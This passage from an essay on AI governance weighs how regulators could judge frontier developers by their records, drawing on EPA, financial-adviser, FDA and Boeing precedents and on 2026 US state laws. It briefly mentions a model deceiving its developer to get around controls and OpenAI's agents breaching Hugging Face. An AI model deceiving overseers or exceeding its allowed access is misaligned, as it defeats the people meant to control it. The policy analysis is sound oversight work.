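| Finding and reporting incidents nobody else had noticed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 19.7% |

Publishing a framework ranks lowest because the law now requires large developers in California to do it, and an opportunist can write one as easily as anyone else. Breaking the framework's rules would be more revealing, but the row on omitted ratings applies to OpenAI only if the Midas Project's claim is correct. Wide access for investigators is harder to fake because the developer can't be sure what they will find. Dropping the pledge counts against a developer because an opportunist had more reason to drop it, but the effect is modest because of the argument about rivals. Reporting unnoticed incidents ranks highest because the developer might have kept them secret by saying nothing.

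All of these ratios are below 2, the figure in the earlier example of Anthropic refusing the Pentagon's terms. Some also point in opposite directions for the same company. An observer who accepted the figures for Anthropic's search and its dropped pledge, and treated them as independent, would raise the probability that the company is trustworthy only from 12 to 13 percent.

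## How regulators in other industries use past conduct

AI developers have short and ambiguous records, whereas regulators of factories, financial advisers and aircraft makers have had decades of conduct to draw on. They have used it to predict what a firm will do next and to give the firm something to lose if it misbehaves. The second use can encourage good conduct even when regulators can't infer a firm's motives from its record.

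### Inspecting firms according to their records

Environmental enforcement in the United States long puzzled economists. *Regulatory Dealing* reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violators it observed, and that those it did pursue could expect a penalty well below the cost of compliance. Yet firms complied a significant part of the time.

In a 1988 model by the economist Winston Harrington, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their records. It rarely inspects firms in the good group. If it catches one of them breaking the rules, it moves that firm to the other group, where inspections are more frequent and fines are larger. A firm that passes an inspection there has a chance of returning to the good group.

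Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with the following numbers.

| | Good group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if inspectors find a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for a violation | 10 | 150 |
| What an inspection can change | A violator moves to the watched group | A firm that complied returns to the good group with probability 0.9 |

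Complying costs a firm in either group 200 per period, and the firm counts a cost in the next period as 0.9 times the same cost now.

Complying costs a firm in the watched group 50 more than the expected fine, so it would break the rules if it cared only about the present. But complying also gives it a 45 percent chance (0.5 × 0.9) of returning to the good group. If the firm complies only while it is in the watched group, its present and future costs total about 880 when it starts there and about 600 when it starts in the good group. Returning is therefore worth about 280, and a 45 percent chance of returning next period is worth about 110 today. That is more than the extra 50, so the firm complies. Starting from the watched group, its costs would total 1,500 if it never complied and 2,000 if it always complied.

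In the good group, the same firm breaks the rules. It risks an expected fine of 10 and a one in five chance of a move that would cost it about 280, which together are far less than the 200 it saves. Over many periods, it spends 69 percent of its time in the good group and complies in the other 31 percent. The regulator would get less compliance by treating every firm alike. If it inspected all firms half the time and fined every violator 300, none would comply, because the expected fine of 150 is less than the 200 a firm saves by breaking the rules.

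All the firms in this model are identical, so differences in their records don't reflect differences in type. With these numbers, the firms with good records are the ones currently breaking the rules. A regulator can use records to influence firms' behaviour, but would be wrong to treat a good record as a sign of good character.

The scheme depends on violators having a realistic chance of leaving the watched group. If a watched firm that passes an inspection is released with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, complying gives it only a 5 percent chance of leaving each period, and it does better by violating and paying the fines. Cason and Gangadharan also describe a harsher design by the economist Joseph Greenberg, which adds a third group for habitual offenders that no firm can leave. This design can greatly reduce violations if inspectors never make mistakes, but if they sometimes mistake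 a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group.

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make 61 choices each for real money. With the numbers in the table, students broke the rules 89 percent of the time in the good group and 37 percent of the time in the watched group, compared with predictions of 100 and 0 percent. When the chance of returning to the good group after a passed inspection was 0.1, they broke the rules 49 percent of the time in the watched group, although the theory predicted that they always would. The incentives changed behavior in the predicted direction, but much less than in the model. Every student broke the rules at least a third of the time, perhaps because a violation hurt no other participant.

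Evidence from real firms is more limited because nobody knows what uninspected firms are doing. Cason and Gangadharan cite Eric Helland's study of the US pulp and paper industry, which found that regulators inspected firms more often for three to six months after finding a violation. Another study, by Heather Eckert, found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

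Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that all firms are identical and have known compliance costs. The results may not hold when firms differ and the regulator doesn't know their costs, as is usual with AI developers. *Regulatory Dealing* proposes a different explanation for the original puzzle, which is that the agency tolerates violations in some contexts to get more compliance in others. If so, a firm's clean penalty record may reflect a bargain with the agency.

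### Repeat offenders among financial advisers

A regulator who wants to predict conduct as well as influence it needs to know how often misconduct repeats. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied this for every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. They took the records of 1.2 million advisers from BrokerCheck, a public database of disciplinary histories, according to PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed*.

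About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had offended more than once. In an earlier version of the paper, Egan and colleagues calculated that prior offenders were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser. The median damages were $40,000, according to their slides.

A bad record therefore raises an adviser's expected risk of misconduct a lot, while a clean one lowers it only modestly. If the 7 percent of advisers with bad records offend at five times the average rate, the other 93 percent must offend at about 0.7 times the average rate. Because there are so many of them, advisers with clean records would still commit about 65 percent of new misconduct, which a regulator who watched only those with bad records would miss.

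It is less clear how much of the pattern comes from the advisers themselves. At some of the largest firms, more than 15 percent of advisers had misconduct records. Egan and colleagues found that firms that hired offenders had more past misconduct themselves, and that misconduct was concentrated at firms serving ordinary investors and in counties whose residents were older, richer and less educated. An adviser may therefore offend again because the new employer has weak controls or customers who are easy to mislead. In that case, the adviser's record still predicts misconduct, but it partly reflects the firms where the adviser worked.

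The repeat rate of one third may also understate how many advisers would have offended again, because those who left the industry could not do so as advisers. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, and PLANADVISER reports that other firms rehired 44 percent of them within a year. Closer scrutiny could bias the rate upward if employers and customers are quicker to report an adviser who already has a record.

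Public records did not drive out the worst firms. Egan and colleagues argue that some firms use a clean reputation to attract sophisticated customers, while others "specialize" in misconduct and serve customers who know less. Unsophisticated investors often don't know that the database exists, according to PLANADVISER, and a bad record does a firm little harm if its customers never look it up.

### Companies that report their own violations

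BrokerCheck lists complaints and penalties brought by others, whereas the EPA also learns about violations from the companies that committed them. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, explains that under the EPA's Audit Policy, the agency may reduce or waive certain penalties for a company that discloses its own violation and commits to policing itself in future. The policy makes an honest report less damaging to the company, but it also gives opportunists an easy way to look responsible.

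In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, to see whether companies that reported their own violations behaved better afterwards. Regulators treated a self-report as a sign that a facility was policing itself well, and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. Toffel and Short concluded that this trust was justified on the whole, because the facilities that had disclosed violations and promised to police themselves improved both their compliance and their environmental performance.

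In a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence that facilities with clean past records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution after committing to police themselves, but no such evidence for facilities with more problematic records. A self-report was therefore a useful sign only from a facility that already had a good record.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Facilities chose whether to report themselves, and a manager who has just replaced faulty equipment may be more willing to admit old violations. In that case, the improvement would have happened without the report. Compliance figures can also improve because inspectors visit self-reporting facilities less often and so find fewer violations, even if nothing there has changed. The fall in pollution events is better evidence because it depends less on how often inspectors visit.

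Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that monitoring companies did more than warning them to make them keep their promises. This suggests that regulators can give self-reporting companies lower priority for inspection but should still inspect them.

### Precertifying software companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried replacing part of its review of medical software with an assessment of the company that made it. Medical software changes much faster than the devices Congress had in mind when it wrote the current rules in 1976. In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert, under which a software company with a strong culture of quality could expect a lighter review of each product. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* describes the idea as approving products based on how much regulators trust the manufacturer.

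According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, the design had four parts. The agency would appraise the company, decide whether a product needed any review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and then monitor how the product performed in use.

The FDA tested the idea on old applications and then on new ones, while the ordinary review still decided every case. According to its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), reviewers were given a summary of the company appraisal in place of some of the usual documents. A medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The FDA concluded that reviewers needed either the full report or a plain statement that the company had passed. With only the statement, they would have to trust the appraisers'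 judgment.

Legal limits made the test very small. Only nine companies took part, because a US agency needs special approval before it collects identical information from ten or more. The FDA could use the new approach only for De Novo applications, a route for new kinds of device, and few products qualified. Any special rules it set for a participant's product would also have applied to equivalent products from companies that nobody had appraised. The agency also could not require participants to provide extra information.

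The appraisals themselves had problems. The FDA had not set its criteria in advance, so the results were too vague to support decisions. It collected 250 indicators and metrics, on things such as complaints, defects and withdrawn updates, but found them hard to compare across companies. Some companies could show only that they had followed their written procedures. The most mature could cite specific times when their data had led them to change a product, which is harder to fake.

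The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, saying that the approach was not practical without new legislation. It had also found that an appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and it considered these reviews particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

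The FDA assumed that well-run companies make safer software, but its Pre-Cert pilot did not establish whether they do. The participants were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and the agency did not report how patients fared with the participants' products. Pre-Cert failed for legal and practical reasons, leaving largely untested whether a company's quality predicts the safety of its next product.

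### Delegated certification at Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the version that the FAA introduced in 2005, in which a company sets up a unit of its own employees to check its designs against federal rules on the FAA's behalf. These units often do more than 90 percent of the certification work. The FAA is supposed to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and examine new or safety-critical ones itself.

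The FAA delegated work to manufacturers partly because it had too few staff and the manufacturers knew their own products best. But the arrangement also required the FAA to trust them, and the industry's record seemed to justify that trust. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation notes that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018.

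In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approving the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that these included the plans covering MCAS, new flight control software.

MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

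The House committee found that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had not told it what they knew. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might require more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 another representative raised concerns within Boeing, but not with the FAA, about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data.

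The FAA had already seen a warning sign in Boeing's record. In December 2015, it reached a settlement with Boeing after finding that some of the FAA's representatives at the company were promoting Boeing's interests. The settlement barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company. In November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 87 percent of the certification tasks for the MAX. In an internal survey that month, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

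A regulator who looked only for violations would have found none in much of this conduct, and would have missed the danger. In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for the MAX. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's certification staff were not independent enough. The House committee also acknowledged that the representatives broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent.

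It is harder to say how far delegation caused the crashes. The House report, written by Democratic staff, examined only Boeing's certification unit, so it could not compare that unit with those of other manufacturers. Aviation authorities around the world delegate work similarly. Boeing was also under heavy pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and FAA offices communicated poorly with one another. The committee found that senior FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so keeping more of the work inside the agency might not have prevented the crashes. The evidence is stronger that the FAA relied on people at Boeing to pass on bad news and that they did not do so about MCAS.

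After the crashes, the FAA treated Boeing rather like a firm in Harrington's watched group. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. HSToday reports that when the FAA recertified the MAX in November 2020, it checked the design changes itself instead of delegating that work. Boeing later earned back the right to issue certificates for new aircraft, which the FAA allowed after renewing the company's delegated authority for three years in May 2025.

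Harrington's scheme assumes that inspectors recognise the violations they see. In October 2024 the inspector general published *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective*, an audit of Boeing's 737 and 787 production. If a regulator cannot find and fix a company's faults, moving that company to the watched group does little.

### What differs for AI

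The adviser study could detect a fivefold difference in risk because it covered 1.2 million people. The latest AI Safety Index covers nine companies, the same number as took part in the FDA's pilot. With so few companies, a regulator cannot reliably estimate how much a bad record raises the chance of another failure, or separate the effect of a company's character from the effects of its products and customers.

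The few events on record are also hard to compare. A factory may run the same process for years, whereas a developer's next model may be able to do things that no earlier one could. The FDA faced the same difficulty. When products change quickly, reviewing each one becomes slow and burdensome, which gives the regulator more reason to judge the producer instead. But the more a product differs from earlier ones, the less the regulator can infer about it from the producer's past success.

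Harrington's scheme also works less well when developers release models quickly. With the numbers above, inspectors take five periods on average to catch a firm that always breaks the rules while in the good group. If each period were the six months between two major models, catching a developer would take two and a half years on average, and it would have released several more models before it faced closer inspection.

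AI regulators could have an advantage over environmental regulators in checking past conduct. Inspectors usually can't measure last year's emissions, but a developer can keep logs of its tests, and Anthropic found its January incident by searching old records months later. In tax experiments that Cason and Gangadharan describe, people complied more when a discovered violation led to audits of their earlier years than when it led to audits of later ones. Someone who expects only later audits can cheat until caught and then behave well until the audits stop. This advantage depends on the developer keeping complete logs.

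The power shift problem also limits how well the threat of closer inspection deters violations. In the numerical example, even a firm certain that inspectors would catch it would lose only about 300 from one violation, including the fine of 50 and the cost of moving to the watched group. It would still commit a single violation worth more than that, such as one that helped a developer reach a far more valuable system.

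Closer inspection after a violation also comes too late for the people already harmed. A financial adviser's firm can often repay a customer, and regulators could ground the 737 MAX after the second crash to prevent a third. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, or a thief copies them, no regulator can withdraw every copy.

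## How AI regulators could judge developers by their conduct

Before a release, an AI regulator has to decide how far to trust the developer. Whether the regulator can use the developer's past conduct depends on what the law allows it to learn and on whether the law applies to companies or only to particular models.

### Regulating developers instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should mainly target the large companies that develop it. The usual alternatives are to regulate models with certain technical properties or to regulate particular uses of AI.

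Their main example of a model-based law is SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it uses more computing power on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen below the bill's threshold. A law could instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, but developers would then have a reason not to look for them.

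Use-based laws regulate the people who use a model, who usually can't detect flaws that arise during training. These laws can also burden far more people. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that under a Texas bill, HB 1709, a small business might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

Rules about models would not cover dangers that come from the company itself, such as a developer failing to vet its staff, guarding a secret algorithm badly or quietly abolishing an internal safety check. US law regulates banks largely as companies because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, regulating any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

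They leave open what such a law should require, and they don't discuss whether a good record should earn lighter treatment. But a regulator that oversees a company, rather than only its models, can keep one file on the company's conduct across many models instead of starting again with each one.

One objection is that a company might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because there are so few leading developers. A second objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to many smaller companies. They have no good answer to this, and argue only that the leading developers would still need special oversight.

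### What current laws record

Three US states have passed laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds yearly outside audits from 2028.

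All three combine a model threshold with a company threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any important change to it within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The table shows the main differences.

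| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

These laws explicitly tie a developer's treatment to its past conduct only through the higher maximum penalties for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. California's penalty section, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, refers to the severity of the violation but not to earlier violations. The regulator in Harrington's model would inspect developers with poor records more often, but no state does this.

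The penalties are also small. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million. New York's new higher maximum, $3 million, equals a little over half an hour of sales at Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $47 billion earlier in 2026.

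The incident reports will leave gaps in the record and could omit many near misses, because a "critical safety incident" generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count only if it fell under this exception.

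The three states keep incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries. This protects a developer that reports honestly from losing customers, but it also prevents customers from learning which developers have poor records. New York requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a model changes hands, although the law doesn't require a review of the new owner's conduct. The state office that administers the RAISE Act can write further reporting rules, including on information after an incident.

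Illinois's audits could produce a more useful record. Each year the auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois law as the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit.

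The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* objects that there is no licence, register or disciplinary board for these auditors. An auditor who hopes to be rehired may be reluctant to report bad news, as some of Boeing's certification staff were.

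The European Union's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $47 billion in turnover, the maximum is about $1.4 billion. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, but doesn't mention earlier violations. The Commission must also take into account any commitments made under the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, so a company may get credit just for making a promise. The Act also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's reputation.

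### Government control of releases in 2026

The US federal government began to intervene in AI model releases in June 2026 without a law specifying when it should. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order allowing officials to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order called participation voluntary. But that month the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline days after unveiling them.

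On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said it should not become "the long-term default".

In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described a shift of power from AI companies to the government. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, but a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

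Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials restricted a model because it was dangerous, because they distrusted its developer or because they disliked the developer's politics. Anthropic had to withdraw its models while it was in court with the government over its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. O'Brien reports that some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny. One of them, the investor David Sacks, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and described Mythos as, in effect, a cyber weapon. Developers may conclude that not warning officials about a dangerous model is safer. But the government also restricted OpenAI's model, which suggests that it had a real security concern and was not simply punishing a critic.

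*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would limit this discretion. Only named senior officials could order a developer to halt an activity or recall a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

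An opportunist can also use published criteria to learn what to imitate. A regulator can reduce this problem by keeping the dates and details of inspections secret, while still publishing its standards and the reasons for each decision.

### Who should do the checking

ARI wants government examiners to check every covered developer at first, asking whether it follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would always judge whether the frameworks are good enough.

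The proposal has several protections against the conflict of interest in Illinois's audits. The regulator would run a fund that developers pay into and use it to pay the verifiers. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In the final phase, the developer would choose one verifier for each kind of risk and the government would assign another, so a large difference between their findings could reveal that one of them was too lenient.

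Other governments are considering private verifiers. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license organisations to audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

Another approach would be an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms and inspects and disciplines them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also runs BrokerCheck, the database used in the study of financial advisers. An AI version could hire experts at industry salaries and keep comparable records on all its members. FINRA can also require a firm with an unusually bad record to set money aside or accept restrictions on its business, a power that the three state laws do not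 provide.

The main objection to an AI body modelled on FINRA is that the industry would have too much influence. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, but an AI body might have fewer than ten members, and each could threaten to withhold its expertise or money. ARI rejects a "self-regulating guild" and would not let private verifiers make rules or form a governing body. As a compromise, the government could write the rules and impose the penalties, while an industry-funded body kept the records.

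### Penalties and occasional checks

A regulator has to decide how much less to check a developer that has behaved well. *Trust or Check?* studies a similar choice faced by users of AI, and treats trust as a decision to check less often.

Suppose a developer earns 4 each round that a user adopts its system, and making the system safe costs 1 per round. From a user who never checks, the developer earns 3 with a safe system and 4 minus any fine with an unsafe one, so it will choose safety only if the fine is more than 1. A user who checks will abandon an unsafe system after the first round. Over ten rounds, the developer would then average 0.4 per round with an unsafe system even without a fine, compared with 3 for a safe one.

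But checking takes effort, so once all developers are safe, users who never check do better than those who do, and checking becomes rarer. If the fine is too low, developers can then profit from unsafe systems. Even a high fine is not always enough, because a developer whose system nobody uses saves money by neglecting safety and pays no fine.

The model has three stable long-run outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody uses, unsafe systems that many people use, and safe systems that many people use. The third arises when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and users can still check at least occasionally.

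One of the users' strategies would also suit a regulator. The user checks every round until the developer has been safe a set number of times in a row. After that, the user continues to check only some rounds, and goes back to checking every round after finding an unsafe one. If the user requires ten safe rounds and then checks one round in ten, they will make about 19 checks over 100 safe rounds.

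In the model, developers pay the fine whenever someone uses their unsafe system, but a real regulator has to discover the violation first. If it discovers one violation in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times what the developer saves to deter violations. Unless the developer also feared for its reputation, a maximum penalty of $3 million would then deter only violations that save less than $300,000, and serious safety work costs a large developer far more than that.

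### How to weigh a record

A regulator can combine separate pieces of conduct by multiplying their likelihood ratios, as long as it doesn't count the same evidence twice. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Conduct | Probability if trustworthy | Probability if opportunist | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month without known misconduct | 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Passing an inspection announced in advance | 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
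| Passing an unannounced inspection | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Postponing a lucrative release because of a fault only the developer knew about | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Having an incident in a given year and reporting it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Deceiving the regulator, with proof | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1/20 |

Regulators should give good conduct more weight when an opportunistic developer would have been unlikely to show it. Passing one unannounced inspection is as much evidence of trustworthiness as about 69 months without incident. None of the three state laws provides for unannounced inspections by the state, and an annual audit gives the developer plenty of time to prepare.

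One proven case of deceit outweighs almost 300 months, or about 25 years, without an incident. A month without an incident is only weak evidence of trustworthiness, because an opportunist can easily stay out of trouble for that long. Deceit is much stronger evidence against a developer, since a trustworthy one will rarely deceive its regulator. The table uses a 2 percent chance of this rather than zero because an employee may lie without the leaders' knowledge.

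How much a finding of deceit should count against a developer depends on how reliably it was proved. If investigators wrongly accused 10 percent of trustworthy developers of deceit, the likelihood ratio would be 1/4 and the finding would outweigh only 138 quiet months. A fair hearing therefore protects the developer and makes the finding more informative. The state laws help by exempting false statements that a developer made in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

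In the table, an honest incident report is neutral evidence about a developer's motives because both types of developer report an incident in 10 percent of years. This rate follows from the assumption that trustworthy developers have an incident in 10 percent of years and always report it, while opportunists have one in 20 percent of years and report it half the time. The incident may still show that the developer's controls are weak, so the regulator can order repairs without thinking worse of the developer's motives.

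If a regulator punished developers for reporting incidents, it would soon receive fewer reports. The state laws penalise developers for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. But a report can reveal that the developer broke its own safety framework, which is a violation, and none of the laws guarantees a lower penalty for disclosing it. The laws could reduce the penalty, as the EPA does for companies that disclose their own violations. Under ARI's proposal, no developer would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

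Regulators should inspect most thoroughly before a large jump in capability, when the power shift problem is most serious. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could be required to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability, whether or not they call the result a new model. Regulators would then know when to inspect.

### A licensing decision

Suppose a developer applies for a licence to release a system that would bring $1 billion in benefits. The regulator estimates that the risk of a disaster is 0.1 percent if the developer is trustworthy and 5 percent if it is an opportunist, which may have hidden bad test results. A trustworthy developer still poses some risk because it can miss a fault. If p is the probability that the developer is trustworthy and H is the harm from a disaster in billions of dollars, the benefits exceed the expected harm when

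H × (0.001p + 0.05(1 − p)) < 1,

which means that p must be greater than

(0.05 − 1/H)/0.049.

The regulator started with a 25 percent probability that the developer was trustworthy. Since then the developer has had 24 quiet months, passed two unannounced inspections, postponed a lucrative release because of a fault only it knew about, and reported one incident. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for these events, in that order, gives about 1.27 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 1, or 20.4. This raises the odds that the developer is trustworthy from 1:3 to about 6.8:1, and the probability to 87 percent.

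The next table shows the probability the regulator needs. The last column covers the case where outside experts have tested the system and the developer has fixed the faults they found, which cuts both risks to a tenth.

| Harm from a disaster | Probability needed without outside tests | Probability needed after outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | 20% | Any |
| $100 billion | 82% | Any |
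| $200 billion | 92% | Any |
| $500 billion | 98% | 61% |
| $1 trillion | 100% | 82% |
| $2 trillion | No probability is enough | 92% |

Without outside tests, the regulator should approve a system that could do $100 billion of harm but refuse one that could do $200 billion, even if it trusts the developer equally in both cases. If the developer passed another unannounced inspection, the probability that it is trustworthy would rise to 93 percent, which is enough to approve the second system. The same increase would take almost six years without incidents.

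If a disaster could cause $2 trillion of harm, the regulator should refuse permission even when certain that the developer is trustworthy, because the 0.1 percent risk of disaster is still too high. Only evidence about the system itself can change that decision. After outside tests, the developer's record is good enough for a system that could cause $1 trillion of harm. A good record should therefore never excuse a developer from testing its new system.

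If the regulator instead had proof that the developer had once deceived it, the probability would fall from 87 to about 25 percent. The regulator could then approve the system without outside tests only if a disaster would cause less than about $27 billion in harm.

The decision also depends on the regulator's assumptions. If an opportunist has an 80 percent chance of passing an unannounced inspection, rather than 50 percent, the developer's record supports only a 73 percent probability that it is trustworthy, and the regulator should refuse the $100 billion system. The regulator should publish its assumptions and check whether reasonable alternatives would change the decision. If they would, it should do more testing rather than argue about the developer's character.

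A newcomer has no record, but it can still earn a provisional licence if the regulator limits the possible harm. Suppose a release to a few vetted customers would bring $100 million in benefits and could do at most $2.5 billion of harm. The harm is 25 times the benefit, as in the first row of the table, so the newcomer's starting probability of 25 percent is enough. The regulator could then let the newcomer serve more customers in stages, with an inspection before each stage. This approach works only if the regulator can withdraw the licence and the newcomer can keep its model secure, so it would not suit a model whose weights anyone can download.

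Established companies would gain an unfair advantage if the regulator rewarded only years without trouble. The regulator can reduce this advantage by weighing conduct according to how strongly it indicates trustworthiness. If an established company and a newcomer each start with a 25 percent probability of being trustworthy, ten years without trouble raise the established company's probability to 53 percent, while passing three unannounced inspections raises the newcomer's to 73 percent. The regulator would have to offer newcomers these inspections early, because otherwise only the companies it already watches could earn a strong record.
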